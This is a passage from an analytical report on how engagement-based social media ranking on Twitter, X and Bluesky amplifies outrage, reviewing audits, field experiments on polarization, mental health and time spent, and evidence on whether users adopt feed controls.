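Neither baseline shows whether users want the extra outrage. Someone might enjoy the angriest posts from the accounts they follow and have no way to ask for only those. For a stated-preference baseline, researchers ask users which posts they want to see and build a feed from the answers. This baseline comes closest to testing for drift, which depends on what users would endorse. But people can rate only the posts that researchers show them, and they may answer carelessly or in ways that flatter themselves.

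*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a common criticism of automated audits. Algorithms reflect what users have taught them, so an audit that ignores users' behaviour cannot show what the algorithm itself amplifies. Twitter's own researchers avoided this problem in an early experiment by studying about two million real users instead of test accounts. The algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but the researchers found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups. The experiment compared political sides and did not measure anger.

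### Errors in the labels

Once researchers have both sets of posts, they need to decide which ones count as outrage. They can ask readers, use a language model or train a classifier, and all three make mistakes. If p is the true share of outrage content, s is the fraction of it that the classifier catches and f is the fraction of other posts that it wrongly flags, then

measured share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

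Suppose outrage posts make up 10% of the baseline feed and 20% of the ranked feed, so the true amplification is 100%. A classifier that catches 80% of outrage posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 12.5% of the baseline feed and 20% of the ranked feed, for a measured amplification of only 60%. When the error rates are the same in both feeds, classification errors make a real difference look smaller.

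Classifier errors can also make two feeds appear to differ in outrage when they don't. Suppose both feeds are really 10% outrage, but the ranked feed contains more excited sports talk, so the classifier wrongly flags 8% of its harmless posts, compared with 5% in the other feed. The measured shares are then 15.2% for the ranked feed and 12.5% for the other, which looks like 22% amplification. Checking the classifier on a general sample of posts won't reveal this problem, so researchers have to check it on posts from each feed separately.

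### Twitter's ranking against the latest posts

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranked timeline with a chronological one in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 American users, some of whom took part more than once. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets of each user's ranked timeline while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed.

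Participants then rated the tweets from both timelines in random order. They judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author was, and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered a tweet political, they also judged which way it leaned and whether it expressed anger, frustration or hostility toward a person or group on the opposite side. This measure of out-group animosity leaves out quarrels within one side and contempt for groups on neither side. Finally, participants said whether they wanted to see tweets like the one they had rated.

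The preprint of the same title, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), gives the averages:

| Outcome | Chronological | Ranked | Difference in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expresses | 0.352 | 0.545 | +0.47 | 0.0002 |
| Tweets hostile to the other side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 | 0.0002 |
| Anger the reader feels | 0.306 | 0.412 | +0.27 | 0.0002 |
| Reader's change of feeling toward the other side | −0.108 | −0.147 | −0.17 | 0.0002 |
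| Reader wants tweets like it | 0.507 | 0.526 | +0.06 | 0.0226 |
| Reader wants tweets like it (political tweets only) | 0.519 | 0.465 | −0.18 | 0.0054 |

The anger scale starts at 0 for "not at all", and the last two rows run from −1 for "no" to 1 for "yes". A negative change of feeling means the reader felt worse about the other side. The standard deviation measures how much users' averages varied in the chronological timeline. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the ranking had no effect. Milli and colleagues tested 26 outcomes, and the significant results remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

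By the formula above, the algorithm amplified tweets hostile to the other side by about 36%, or three extra tweets in every hundred. The absolute change is small partly because most of the tweets weren't political. An earlier version of the paper, published under the same title by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives shares for political tweets alone. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% out-group animosity, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological timeline. Animosity was therefore about 21% more common among the political tweets the algorithm chose. The rest of the 36% increase probably comes from the algorithm showing more political tweets, although the two sets of figures may be averaged differently.

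Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall but liked the ranked political tweets less than those in the chronological timeline, which ignores content. Both averages for political tweets are well above zero, so on balance users still wanted the political tweets the algorithm chose. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline, so the company's measure of success favored a timeline whose political tweets users said they liked less.

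Tweets from the user's political opponents also made up a larger share of the political tweets in the ranked timeline (16%) than in the chronological one (11%). The share from the user's own side differed less, at 50% in the ranked timeline and 48% in the chronological one.

Readers may misjudge an author's anger, especially when the author is an opponent. Milli and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4, a language model, label the tweets, and its labels showed the same general pattern. GPT-4 received only the text, without the images or links, so its mistakes should differ from the readers' mistakes. The agreement makes it less likely that either set of mistakes explains the result.

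The sample was younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users overall, and the study covers only the first ten tweets of each timeline. It also can't show whether readers' immediate feelings lasted. Longer experiments can address that question. For example, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned X users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks.

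The 36% may also underestimate the algorithm's full effect. People tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and authors may have learned to write the kinds of posts it promotes. Both would add anger to the posts in the chronological timeline too, and the comparison measures only the remaining difference between the two timelines.

### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also used the survey answers to build a third timeline. For each user, they took the roughly twenty tweets that user had rated, scored them 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. Unlike the main comparison, this analysis was exploratory, meaning they had not committed to it in advance.

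Compared with Twitter's ranking, the stated-preference timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan attacks. Almost all the reduction in attacks came from removing those on the reader's own side, while attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common. The stated-preference timeline also had fewer tweets from opponents. The two timelines did not differ significantly in their effect on how readers felt about the two sides.

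Users would find this timeline calmer, but much of what remained could still express contempt for the other side. Drift may therefore not be only a failure to listen to users. Many people dislike outrage mainly when they are its target, so a system that follows their wishes closely may keep showing them outrage aimed at others.

Because stated preference had only three possible scores, many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group animosity, hostile content fell sharply and users didn't see more of their own side. This small change didn't lower the feed's stated-preference score, because it only chose between tweets with the same score. A finer scale might have shown that users preferred some tied tweets to others, but the result suggests that a feed can show less hostility without going against what people ask for.

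Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen about half of the tweets in the pool. If civil tweets from the other side were rare in that pool, users had little chance to say they wanted them. A platform choosing from thousands of posts might find more civil ones.

### X's ranking and users' own values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares what the algorithm promotes with what users say matters to them in life. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each user's For You feed and their Following feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow.

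The researchers asked participants how important 19 basic values were to them, including tradition, caring and security. A language model trained on human judgments identified these values in the posts. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to be promoted to the For You feed. Strangers' posts don't affect the result because this followed-accounts baseline excludes them.

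For each user, the researchers ranked the 19 values twice, once by their importance to the user and once by how much the algorithm promoted them. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed. Users' values had an average correlation of 0.302 (95% confidence interval 0.284 to 0.320) with the posts of the accounts they followed, but −0.150 (−0.169 to −0.132) with what the algorithm promoted. Users had mostly chosen accounts that shared their values, but from those accounts the algorithm tended to pick posts expressing values the users cared less about.

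The mismatch was clearer for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041). A second, preregistered study found −0.199 for Democrats and +0.037 for Republicans. The Democratic result was similar in both studies, while the Republican result was close to zero and changed sign.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. Users mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the average correlation for replies was close to zero (−0.070 for Democrats and 0.056 for Republicans). In ranking code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. If people reply to posts they object to, a ranking that rewards replies will show them more of those posts.

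The evidence for this explanation is thin. The engagement data cover 961 actions by 149 participants, and only 6.8% of those actions, or about 65, were replies. The study also only observed existing behaviour and did not test the effect of changing the weight on replies, as Epstein acknowledged to 404 Media in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

The study reported under Stanford University's headline *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* measured how well posts matched users' stated values, not how much outrage the posts expressed. A calm post praising religious tradition counts as a mismatch for someone who cares little about tradition, while a furious post about cruelty to refugees may match the values of someone who cares about strangers. The results therefore show that X's ranking departed from what users said they valued, but not that it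 made their feeds angrier.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

Outside researchers can't normally change the ranking on a large platform, but Bluesky lets them build their own feeds. William Brady and ten colleagues used this to run a randomized experiment, published in Nature in 2026. According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, they recruited 2,000 American Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Each participant had one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election and answered weekly surveys. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, imitating the feeds of X and Meta, another was chronological, and the third used a new design called "diversified extremity".

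Because the three groups were assigned at random, differences in what they saw came from the feeds, not from differences between the people using them. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, the largest increases of any type of content measured. The election can't explain these increases, since users of both feeds lived through it, but it may have given the engagement ranking more angry material to promote.

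Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from Northwestern's business school, reports that political posts increased by 57.3% after the election. The 80% figure may therefore describe outrage more accurately than politics, or the two figures may have been calculated differently. The university's account also omits the starting share and the margin of error. Without the starting share, readers can't tell whether an 80% rise took outrage from 5% of a feed to 9% or from 20% to 36%.

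Kellogg Insight reports that, of more than 20 million Bluesky posts, nearly a quarter contained political language and 6% were toxic. If a quarter of a user's chronological feed were also political, a 57.3% increase would raise that share to about 39%.

The diversified extremity feed reduced the influence of the small group of users who post most and express the most extreme views. It showed people less toxic and outraged content than the engagement-based feed did. After the election, its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did, so showing less of this content doesn't seem to have made the platform duller.

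The two descriptions differ on how the feed did this. Northwestern University describes a design that ranked "super-posters" lower, made toxic posts less likely and made constructive dialogue more likely. Kellogg Insight describes one that reduced the reach of the most amplified accounts without moderating content, with the fall in toxicity as a side effect. If Kellogg Insight is right, a platform could reduce outrage without deciding which posts are outrageous. That would address some worries about political bias, but not all, because one side may have more super-posters than the other.

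The engagement-based feed also made people think their network was more hostile to the other party, particularly after the election, and made them less accurate about how other people viewed toxic posts. The accounts again conflict, this time on the direction of the error. According to Northwestern University, users underestimated how much others disapproved of toxic posts, but according to Kellogg Insight, they overestimated it.

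The feeds had no significant effect on what participants posted, liked or shared. This is weak evidence that ranking doesn't affect behaviour, because eight weeks is a short time and hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic or morally charged posts under any feed, which would make a small change hard to detect.

Most participants in the same study weren't replying to angry posts, but the engagement-based feed showed them more of these posts. Brady's explanation is that such algorithms respond to engagement across the whole community, and a small group produces most of the engagement with extreme content. A user's feed could therefore grow angrier because of other people's reactions, even if the user ignored every fight. Hiding a few posts might do little to change this, because the signal comes from thousands of other people.

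### From default feeds to steered ones

These studies cover Twitter in early 2023, X in late 2024 and custom feeds on Bluesky around one election. All participants were American, and Bluesky's users lean left. The results provide little evidence about video feeds such as TikTok's, where people may watch angry posts without replying to them.

X has also changed since the audits. 404 Media reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, told users in August 2026 that predicting replies had been the largest source of "ragebait". Bier said that X had begun favouring predicted replies to friends' posts in July, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. His statement supports the idea that rewarding replies spreads hostility. If his estimate is accurate, older figures for X may now be too high.

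In all three studies, the platform or the researchers set up the feed being measured, and no participant used a slider or a written request to change it. Milli and colleagues' stated-preference timeline is the closest match to a user-steered feed, but its users judged tweets after reading them, whereas someone writing a request has to imagine posts they haven't seen.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) examines feeds that users configured by choosing which values they wanted posts to express. The order of posts in those feeds was uncorrelated with their order in the engagement-based feeds, so steering can change a feed a great deal. But the re-ranked feeds contained more posts that strongly expressed values of every kind. Because moral anger often expresses a value, such a feed could be calmer or angrier than the one it replaced.

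An audit of a steered feed would also need to compare it with the available posts on the subject the user asked for, rather than with the user's chronological feed. Suppose 10% of the chronological feed is outrage content, and the share rises to 40% in the steered feed after the user asks for local politics. Measured against the chronological feed, amplification is 300%. But if 35% of the available posts about local politics are outrage content, most of that increase comes from the user's choice of subject. Measured against those posts, the ranking adds only about 14%.

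## Weighing what extra outrage does to users

A feed can contain more outrage without harming the person who reads it, so measuring amplification alone isn't enough to decide whether a platform should step in. Extra outrage might spoil someone's mood for a few minutes, make them think worse of the other party, add to anxiety or depression, or keep them on the app for longer. These effects don't always occur together. A reader may be furious for a few hours without holding a grudge, or may spend more time on a site even though it makes them unhappy.

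The best evidence comes from field experiments, in which researchers change the feeds of randomly chosen users and compare those users with others whose feeds they leave alone. Researchers working without a platform's cooperation often use a browser extension, a program that rearranges or hides posts before they appear. It works on a computer but not in a phone app, so participants still see their ordinary feeds on their phones.

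Most of these experiments report effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much people ordinarily differ from one another. If a change to the feed raises a score by 0.03 SD and scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the changed group will outscore a random person from the other group about 50.8% of the time. With an effect of 0.15 SD, the figure is about 54.2%.

### Feelings while scrolling

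Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed what X users saw for a week during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They reported the study in 2024 as *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, and *Science* published it in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile. This measure overlaps with outrage but isn't identical to it, since a post can express these attitudes without anger.

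The 1,256 participants who finished took part in one of two parallel experiments, each with its own comparison group. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed and cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the user's own politics, taken from other participants' feeds, and raised exposure by 23%. Both experiments lasted ten days, and the feeds stayed unchanged for the first three. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that, because of possible censorship concerns, the team did not remove any posts.

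The researchers also placed short surveys inside the feed, close to where the extension had moved or inserted a hostile post, and asked users to rate their emotions from 0 to 100. Users who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger 5.1 points lower than the comparison group and their sadness 3.7 points lower. Users who saw more rated their anger 5.1 points higher and their sadness 4.4 points higher. Neither change affected how calm or excited users felt.

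The effect on mood seems to fade quickly. After the experiment, treated users did not differ significantly from the others in how often they recalled feeling these emotions on social media over the past week. But they answered on a five-point scale from "never" to "all the time", which may be too coarse to detect a few minutes of irritation.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment, tested five alternative ranking algorithms on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers occasionally asked users, in the feed, whether reading the platform that day had made them angry, sad or disgusted. The algorithms made no significant difference to the answers. However, the researchers collected only 2,297 answers, and the question didn't appear next to a hostile post, so this result is weak evidence against the earlier finding.

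Momentary anger isn't always a harm, and none of these surveys asked people whether their anger seemed justified.

### Warmth toward the other side

Piccardi's team also asked participants how warmly they felt toward people in the other party, from 0 to 100 degrees. A week with fewer hostile posts left users 2.1 degrees warmer than the comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and a week with more left them 2.5 degrees colder (−4.79 to −0.17). The true effects could therefore be close to zero or nearly double the estimates. The researchers found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

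The two effects are about the same size, although the cut changed the feed much more than the increase did. Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile, so a 91% cut removes roughly 15 hostile posts a day and a 23% increase adds only about four. If each hostile post counted equally, the increase should have had about a quarter of the effect of the cut. Adding a hostile post may therefore have a larger effect than removing one, which would be a problem if a feed gradually became more hostile. But the inserted posts all matched the user's politics, and the confidence intervals are wide enough that the two effects could differ greatly in size.

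Stray and colleagues tested gentler changes for longer. Their experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, and most participants had spent three to four months with a changed feed by the last survey. Expert judges selected three of the five rankers in a competition, and the team chose the other two. Several rely on the idea of "bridging" content, posts that people on both sides are likely to value or that help them understand each other.

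| Ranker | What it did | Polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Time on X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts that showed qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
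| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add News | Added news from 95 outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |

Across all five rankers, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The polarization index combines thermometer ratings with questions about how comfortable people would be with friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points from an average of 40, but this change narrowly missed the 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

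About half of this change came from users feeling cooler toward their own party. Warmth toward the other party rose by 0.025 SD and warmth toward their own fell by 0.028 SD, and neither shift was significant by itself. A smaller gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean opponents like each other much more.

The ranker that lowered outrage did better than its otherwise similar counterpart, but the difference could be due to chance. Outrage also counted for little in the ranker's formula, where moral outrage had a weight of −1/18 and each bridging quality had a weight of 1/6. The experiment shows that a mixture of changes can reduce polarization slightly, but not how much of the reduction came from showing people less outrage.

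In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks and found no effect on affective polarization. About three quarters of the users had been using the ranked feed beforehand, so the experiment switched the algorithm off for some people and on for others.

Switching the ranked feed on shifted users' views on policy and current events by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. For example, they gave more priority to immigration and crime, and were more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching it off did not shift views back. Gauthier and colleagues argue that people who tried the ranked feed began following conservative activists and continued to see their posts. These users' chronological feeds contained 28% more posts by such activists than the feeds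 of people who had stayed on the chronological setting.

People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may also react differently. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other background characteristics, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality.

Likewise, a user who followed accounts because of a request in a steered feed would still follow them after the request expired, even if they switched to an unranked feed.

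The persistence of followed accounts may also help explain the null results of experiments that academics ran with Meta on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In separate tests, they restored the chronological feed, reduced reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources and removed political advertisements. According to Stray and colleagues' summary, none of these changes affected polarization or a range of other political attitudes. The chronological test switched the algorithm off for people who were already used to it and who may already have followed the accounts that mattered.

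### Anxiety, depression and loneliness

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding toxic posts and comments worsened users' mental health. For six weeks, an extension hid items on Facebook, X and Reddit that a classifier scored above 0.33. The score predicted the share of human readers who would call an item toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to drive someone out of a conversation. Toxic items made up about 7.8% of what the comparison group saw and almost none of what the treated group saw.

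The main analysis covers 664 people who answered standard questionnaires on anxiety and depression. Among those with filtered feeds, symptoms rose by 0.15 SD relative to the comparison group. Anxiety rose by 0.7 points on a 21-point scale and depression by 1.0 point on a 27-point scale. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either rose by 12.1 percentage points, a big change given that 31% of the sample had such symptoms at the start.

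The researchers think the filter made people feel less connected. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, while anger did not change significantly. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from friends and acquaintances, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around topics more than personal ties. Most of the toxic political posts with a clear leaning came from the user's own side, so hiding them may have left people feeling that nobody was fighting for the causes they cared about.

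Several checks support the result. Hiding random posts from some of the comparison group did not worsen their symptoms, so the effect doesn't appear to come from hiding posts in general. Results were similar in a round during the 2024 election campaign and another in mid-2025. The effect was still 0.13 SD after twelve weeks, though that estimate is less precise.

These results also call for caution. The loneliness result comes from only 342 survey responses, and it falls to 0.21 SD when the researchers add less suitable data from the first round. The main effect has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.25 SD, and even its central estimate looks large beside the researchers' benchmarks. Quitting Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterms improved well-being by 0.09 SD, and quitting it before the 2020 election improved emotional state by about 0.06 SD. It would be surprising if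 hiding a twelfth of a feed harmed users more than quitting Facebook helped them.

Larger experiments also found no change in general well-being. The five rankers shifted it by −0.003 SD (standard error 0.019), and Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect in either direction. These studies used broader questions about mood and life satisfaction and mostly moved or added posts instead of hiding them, so they don't directly contradict the mental health study. But they make it less likely that modest ranking changes have large effects on how people feel about their lives.

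None of this means that more outrage is good for people, because the experiment removed nearly all toxic content from an ordinary feed and did not test what happens when the share doubles. Toxicity also differs from outrage, since the classifier would flag a rude joke between friends as toxic. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues don't argue against moderation, and they suggest warning labels that users can click past and lighter rules for posts by friends than by public figures.

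### Time spent on the platform

Two of the same researchers were on an earlier team that measured how hiding toxic content affects a platform's business. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in 2022. Their extension recorded ordinary use for two weeks, then hid toxic text for six weeks. The paper gives the cut-off as a toxicity score of 0.3, but a ProMarket summary by one of the researchers gives it as 0.2. The filter hid 7% of posts, comments and replies.

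Hiding toxic posts led people to use the platforms less. An index of engagement, which included time, posts, reactions and clicks on advertisements, fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, and users saw 27% fewer advertisements there. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mostly other social media such as Reddit. A company that hides toxic posts could therefore lose users' time to a competitor that doesn't.

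The filter also made users' own posts 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, though it never hid those posts. Hostility appears to be partly contagious, so showing a user less of it may also reduce how much that user passes on.

Less time on a platform doesn't necessarily make people worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, the researchers varied how toxic the posts were. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. The researchers then asked how much money people would want to read similar posts again. There was some evidence that people demanded more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, but no significant difference for a post that was merely profane. Hateful posts may attract attention that people would rather not have given, much like the moreish posts in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

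Stray and colleagues found mixed effects on time spent. They estimate that overall, time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants averaged about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3 on X in the browser, so these are changes of roughly −7%, −11% and +11%. However, the supplement gives almost identical figures for the two Uprank Bridging rankers alone, so the overall estimates may mostly describe those two. Diverse Approval cut time on X by half a minute, despite the overall rise there.

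The rise on X still suggests that the platform had not already tuned its feed to hold attention as well as possible, since outsiders produced the rise with a browser extension. In their post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's organizers say they don't know why X differed from the other two platforms.

More time on X didn't come with better experiences. Participants reported whether they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen content that affected them badly or was bad for the world. Across all rankers and platforms, their answers worsened by 0.038 SD, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The organizers suggest that they hadn't tested the rankers enough with users, or that news about the other side is depressing even when it softens people's attitudes.

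The other X experiments had mixed results on engagement. Piccardi's team found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes when they moved hostile posts up or down. In an exploratory analysis, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's full algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 SD. That algorithm also promotes entertainment, so the increase can't be attributed to outrage alone.

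### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments changed different things, and some of their apparent contradictions disappear when their designs are side by side.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length of the change | What shifted | What didn't shift significantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2020 | From ranked to chronological | Around the 2020 election | Political content seen, engagement | Polarization, political attitudes |
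| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts lowered or inserted | 7 days | Anger and sadness in the feed, warmth toward the other party | Emotions recalled later, time spent |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankers | 3 to 4 months by the last survey | Polarization, reported experience, time spent | Well-being, empathy, support for violence |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switched on | From chronological to ranked | 7 weeks | Engagement, policy views, accounts followed | Polarization, well-being |
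| Gauthier and colleagues, switched off | From ranked to chronological | 7 weeks | None of the main outcomes | Engagement, policy views, polarization, well-being |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, engagement | Toxic text hidden | 6 weeks | Time spent, advertisements seen, toxicity of users' own posts | Mix of topics seen |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, mental health | Toxic text hidden | 6 weeks | Anxiety, depression, loneliness | Anger |

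The amount of hostility removed is probably the most important difference. Piccardi's extension cut hostile political posts from about 11% of the feed to about 1%. Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one removes them much less precisely. In Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, the two feeds differed by only about three hostile tweets per hundred. If such posts do make people dislike the other party, a survey could easily miss the effect of so small a change.

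The experiments also covered very different shares of people's time online. Piccardi's team told participants to use X only through the browser, and participants kept it open for an average of 44 minutes a day. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the extension recorded less than nine minutes a day across three platforms, even though half the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. They probably did most of their browsing on their phones, where the rankers couldn't change anything. This may be why several months of new rankings had a smaller effect than one week of intensive filtering.

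A one-week experiment can't show whether users get used to a calmer feed or whether the effect builds up. Stray and colleagues expect users to adjust to a new ranking within about three months, so they believe they measured a lasting effect. But they surveyed people only while the rankers were running, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the effect would remain after a platform went back to its old ranking.

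An experiment's starting point can also hide an effect. Most of the experiments made ordinary feeds calmer, whereas drift adds outrage. Only the experiment that inserted hostile posts and the one that switched on X's algorithm come close to testing drift. Both changed people's attitudes, though not the same ones. Nobody in these experiments had asked for the extra content. Users who request partisan arguments might be used to them, or might be especially susceptible to them.

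Finally, some outcomes are harder to change than others. Feelings about political parties build up over many years, while a view on a current criminal investigation can change in weeks. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this as a reason X's algorithm changed opinions on the news but not affective polarization. A team that measured only one of these outcomes could have concluded that the algorithm was harmless or that it was powerful, depending on which it chose.

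### Small effects on a large platform

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-point reduction with the long-term trend. The gap between how Americans feel about the two parties has widened by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, so the reduction equals roughly two and a half years of that increase. The comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is for any one person, whose gap shrinks from about 40 points to 38.5. It also doesn't show that ranking algorithms caused the trend, which began long before social media.

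The argument that such effects matter depends on how many people are affected. Suppose a platform has 100 million users whose hostility follows a bell curve, and a new ranking lowers each user's hostility by 0.027 standard deviations. No single user would notice a difference, but the share of users more than two standard deviations above the old average would fall from about 2.28% to 2.13%, a drop of around 140,000 people. This assumes that the most hostile users change as much as everyone else, which none of the experiments has shown.

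Stray and colleagues also expect a larger effect if a platform made the change itself, partly because it would reach people's phones. Users who saw less hostility would pass less of it on, as the toxicity-hiding experiment suggests. Politicians and journalists would have less reason to write angry posts if those posts no longer spread as well. A ranking change also keeps working for as long as it stays in place, whereas one-off exercises, such as a conversation with an opponent, reduce the gap by 5.4 points on average, but the reduction may not last. These arguments are plausible, but the experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals and couldn't test what happens when everyone's feed changes at once.

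Opponents of strong limits can cite the same data. The rankers had no significant effect on support for political violence or on empathy for the other side, the outcomes that would make polarization most dangerous. Some political scientists doubt that disliking the other party leads people to support violence or undemocratic behaviour, as Stray and colleagues acknowledge. Users also reported slightly worse experiences, and the mental health study raises the possibility that aggressive filtering makes some people lonelier. A limit that nobody can switch off would impose these drawbacks on every user, including those who gain nothing from it.

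Add News also reduced polarization about as much as the ranker that lowered toxic posts, without removing or demoting anything. If a platform can get the same benefit by adding posts, it has a weaker reason to restrict what people see. But Add News had the worst effect on reported experience, so users might not welcome it.

The experiments give some support for moving the most hostile political posts down a feed, which made people slightly warmer toward their opponents with no detectable loss of engagement. They give much less support for hiding everything a toxicity classifier flags. These conclusions cover only the effects on readers, because none of the experiments measured what happens to the people whom hostile posts attack. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite separate evidence that reducing hateful content online can reduce hate crimes offline, so a limit that protects targets could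 be worth having even if it did not benefit the average reader.

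## Checking whether user controls protect the people who use them

A limit that nobody can switch off is harder to justify if people can already protect themselves by adjusting their own feeds. For a control to protect someone, that person has to use it, the feed has to follow it, and the result has to leave them better off. Researchers know most about whether people use the controls and least about whether using them leaves people better off.

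### How many people use the controls

*How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice?* (Shakhina, Skotida and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, in which only about a quarter of social media users said they had ever used a tool to filter what appears in their feeds. *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds* (Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) reviews some reasons people don't use these tools. Some don't know that an algorithm chooses the posts they see. Others don't know that a particular setting exists, and those who find it may leave it alone because they can't tell what it would do. Bluesky said of its settings for who may reply to a post that "many people don't realize they exist", according to PPC Land's *bluesky tests new features to improve reply quality and user control*.

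Ofcom and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural research to policy, tested how much the design of a control matters. In late 2023, 3,500 British adults signed up to WeConnect, a mock social network, and chose between "All content types" and "Reduced sensitive content". They then browsed 24 posts and videos. The full feed contained 12 items of hate, violence or misinformation, and the reduced feed contained two.

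When neither option was pre-selected, 24% of people chose the reduced feed. The share was 15% when "All content types" was pre-selected, and 29% when examples of sensitive content appeared on the same screen instead of behind a "Learn more" link. Only five people in the first group had clicked that link. People who saw the examples were no better at recognising sensitive posts in a later quiz, so the examples probably worked by drawing attention to the choice.

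After browsing, participants could change their setting with one click. In the group with no pre-selected option, 87% kept their first choice, and no other group differed significantly. Shakhina and colleagues had expected more switching among people who had "All content types" pre-selected, because some would have accepted it without thinking. The default therefore left nearly one person in ten with a setting they would not otherwise have picked, even after a chance to change it.

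People may keep the default feed out of inertia, or many may not care much which of the two feeds they get. Shakhina and colleagues suggest that some would rather hide individual posts than choose between two broad settings. If so, the default did less harm than it seems, but a platform still shouldn't treat an unchanged setting as proof of what a user wants.

Ofcom's *Behavioural insights to empower social media users* (2024) reports a second trial, which interrupted people while they browsed and invited them to check their settings. Without a prompt, 4% of participants checked. With one, between 17% and 23% did, and a message about how easy the settings were to change worked better than one about being in control. Prompts that appeared after someone had engaged with sensitive content worked slightly better than earlier ones (21% against 18%). Even with the best message, more than three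 quarters of people did not look at their settings, let alone change them.

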